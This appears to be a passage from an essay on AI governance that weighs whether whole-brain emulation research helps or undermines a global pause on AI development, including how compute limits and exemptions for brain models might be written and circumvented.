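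Legal enforcement would be harder still. Byrnes notes that basic research that might make enriching uranium cheaper is still legal everywhere, and that US export controls on an algorithm failed in practice and then in court. Benson-Tilsen relies instead on treaties, professional norms and stigma. He thinks these could delay AI considerably, though not forever, by making people reluctant to share their findings.

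Restrictions would also make partial emulations harder to test, because outside scientists can't find mistakes in learning rules they aren't allowed to see.

### Emulation under a pause

The arguments for and against emulation both become stronger if governments halt AI development. The commenter who favoured animal tests thought emulation had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in open competition with AI companies. If AGI research were banned, however, he thought publicly funding emulation would be the safest way forward, because it would give humanity a route to greater intelligence without building an alien mind. According to the memo, which is sceptical overall, most of the value of emulation research also lies in scenarios with a global moratorium.

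Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation research is AGI research and would weaken the pause while appearing to comply with it. He would rather neuroscientists look for ways to make living people more intelligent. Byrnes doubts this would change much, because more intelligent people would be better at both building dangerous AI and making AI safe.

Which of them is right would depend partly on how the pause was written. The obvious rule is a limit on computing power, because governments can find large data centres. Applied to brain models, this limit would perversely block only the last step, the only one that produces a person. Nobody could run a complete human emulation on 20,000 chips, but researchers could still run a mouse emulation on 16 and do most experiments on how the cortex learns.

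An exemption for emulation would have the opposite fault. A company could call its product a brain model, fill most of it in by machine learning and train it on whatever work it liked. A safe exemption would have to depend on what people did with a model, whatever they called it. It might allow them to scan brains, measure neurons and run the resulting models, but forbid them to enlarge a simulated cortex or train one on tasks. Inspectors would need to see the training code and the source of every important parameter. Even then, the project would produce knowledge that anyone could use if the pause ended early, so a government that wanted emulations would have to be confident that it could keep its pause in place until they were finished.
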